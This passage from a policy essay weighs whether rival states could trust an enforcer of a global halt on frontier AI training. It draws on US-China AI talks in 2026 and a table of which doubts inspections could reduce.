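Another commenter raised a problem that reduces that advantage. After the chips were destroyed, every government would regard the responsible group as an enemy, and countries would rebuild their factories. To prevent this, the group would need the power to defeat every army and might have to become a world government. A state would be better placed than a company because it would start with an army and a diplomatic service. But it would still have to keep others from rebuilding for as long as the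 halt lasted, and during that time it would need them to believe that it had stopped too.

The debate did not settle whether a state should ever enforce a halt alone. Neither side disputed that the plan would frighten people. An enforcer that expects to need its rivals' trust later could reduce their fear by announcing the limits it would accept, before it has the power to ignore them.

### The United States and China in late 2026

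Neither the United States nor China has stopped frontier AI development or agreed to, so neither has had to judge whether the other's halt is real. But their recent talks show how each reacts to much smaller proposals.

#### Why Beijing suspects a trap

American and Chinese leaders first discussed the dangers of AI in 2023, near San Francisco, and sent delegations to Switzerland for talks the following year. Four people who attended those talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical. It turned the conversation to American export controls on chips, which Beijing regards as an attempt to hold China back.

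Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials "naturally" see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". He also thinks they took little interest in loss of control because they did not share the American belief in AGI. From that position, China can object that the danger seems to come mainly from American companies, which could simply slow down. It can also object that a limit on everyone would preserve the lead of the country that was ahead when it began.

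The second objection is strong. Bessent says that the United States is ahead and must stay ahead. AsiaOne reports that the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The restrictions also cover chips that Chinese organisations rent in other countries. A Chinese official would naturally ask whether a worldwide limit on computing was a safety measure or the next export control.

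Despite its suspicion, Beijing agreed with Washington in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The agreement restricted a use of AI that neither side wanted and did not limit how capable either side's systems could become.

#### Why some Americans expect Beijing to cheat

Dodge and Hochberg take the opposite view of China's motives in an article published in July 2026 by the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank in Virginia. They argue that Beijing wants arms control for AI because China is behind and would gain if others slowed down, and because it intends to cheat. They say American courts and officials would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese organisations did not.

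Dodge and Hochberg base this on China's record with trade agreements and on German and Soviet violations of earlier treaties. These are reasons for caution, but they do not show what China would do in this case, and Dodge and Hochberg offer no direct evidence that China intends to cheat. Their claim that American institutions rule out American cheating is also too strong, given the secrecy rules for special access programmes.

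The article says that meaningful verification is almost impossible against a hostile government, because the same model can do harmless work in the morning and harmful work at noon. That is a fair objection to a treaty on how states use AI, but, like Vaynman and Volpe's prediction about AI, it has less force against a ban on large training runs. According to a footnote, Anthropic's Claude, an AI system, largely wrote the section that makes this claim, and the two named authors edited it.

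Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny AI technology to China as broadly as possible and to advance as fast as it can, which may be the most revealing part of their article for a Chinese reader. Sullivan's account differs from theirs on whether Beijing wants limits at all, yet each side's suspicion worries the other. Chinese officials who fear a trap can cite Americans who openly want a lasting advantage, and Americans who expect cheating can cite China's reluctance to discuss the risks.

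#### What the dialogue has produced

The mood changed somewhat in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments because it could break into computer systems. On 20 September, Bessent proposed in New York that the two countries warn each other about serious AI incidents. He said Washington wanted more transparency between the world's two leading AI powers (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). The proposal left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Leaving them out made the proposal easier to agree on but set aside China's main complaint.

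Trump and Xi accepted the alert system a few days later. The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Taiwanese news site UDN counts the September talks between Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng as the first round, and its report, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave 27 November as the date of the next.

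Bessent set modest aims for the dialogue on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel for incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He presented this as a way for the two countries to avoid misunderstandings while they kept competing.

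The day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement. China's official news agency reported only that Xi had spoken of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

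None of this limits the development of AI. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow anything to "control or stifle" the technology, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. Afterwards he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations" for safety, Frudd reports. A Chinese analyst trying to predict American policy could use these remarks to support almost any conclusion.

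The alert channel could still help a later halt. If each government promptly warned the other about incidents that embarrassed it, and the other could confirm the details, both would build a record of honesty on a subject where lying was tempting. A few years of such reports would be better evidence of whether to believe an enforcer than a promise it made on the day the halt began. But the channel could also reduce trust. If one side learned from the news about an incident that the other had known about for weeks, it would expect the other to keep quiet about a secret programme too.

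### Which doubts evidence could reduce

Inspectors can help most with doubts about what exists, and less with doubts that come from the rival's own conduct, its officials' interests or its fear of the enforcer's next government.

| What the rival suspects | What could reduce the doubt | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| The enforcer has a secret programme now | Chip counts, and searches at places the rival chooses | Places that inspectors cannot reach |
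| Companies are continuing on the state's behalf | Inspections of companies, financial records and prosecutions | Private instructions |
| The government does not know what its developers or their AI systems are doing | Prompt reports of its own breaches, and logs that nobody can alter | Breaches that nobody has noticed |
| The enforcer staged a clean inspection | A standard of proof that both sides agreed beforehand | A rival that rejects every standard |
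| The enforcer is cheating, because the rival is | Little, though an amnesty might end the rival's own cheating | The rival's knowledge of how easy hiding was |
| A later government will restart | Little beyond the destruction of chips and other means of restarting | The later government's choice |

A rival's officials may also pretend to doubt that the enforcer has stopped, in order to win concessions or excuse their own programme. The enforcer could test this by offering exactly the inspection the rival has asked for. If the rival accepts, both sides learn something. If it immediately asks for something else, the enforcer has some evidence that more access will not satisfy it, although the rival may simply have thought of a better place to look.

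The enforcer should continue inspections even if such a rival disbelieves them, because ending them would also deprive other countries of evidence. It could make the rival's safety depend less on believing that the enforcer has stopped, by destroying more of its own chips or giving the rival a second key to those that remain.
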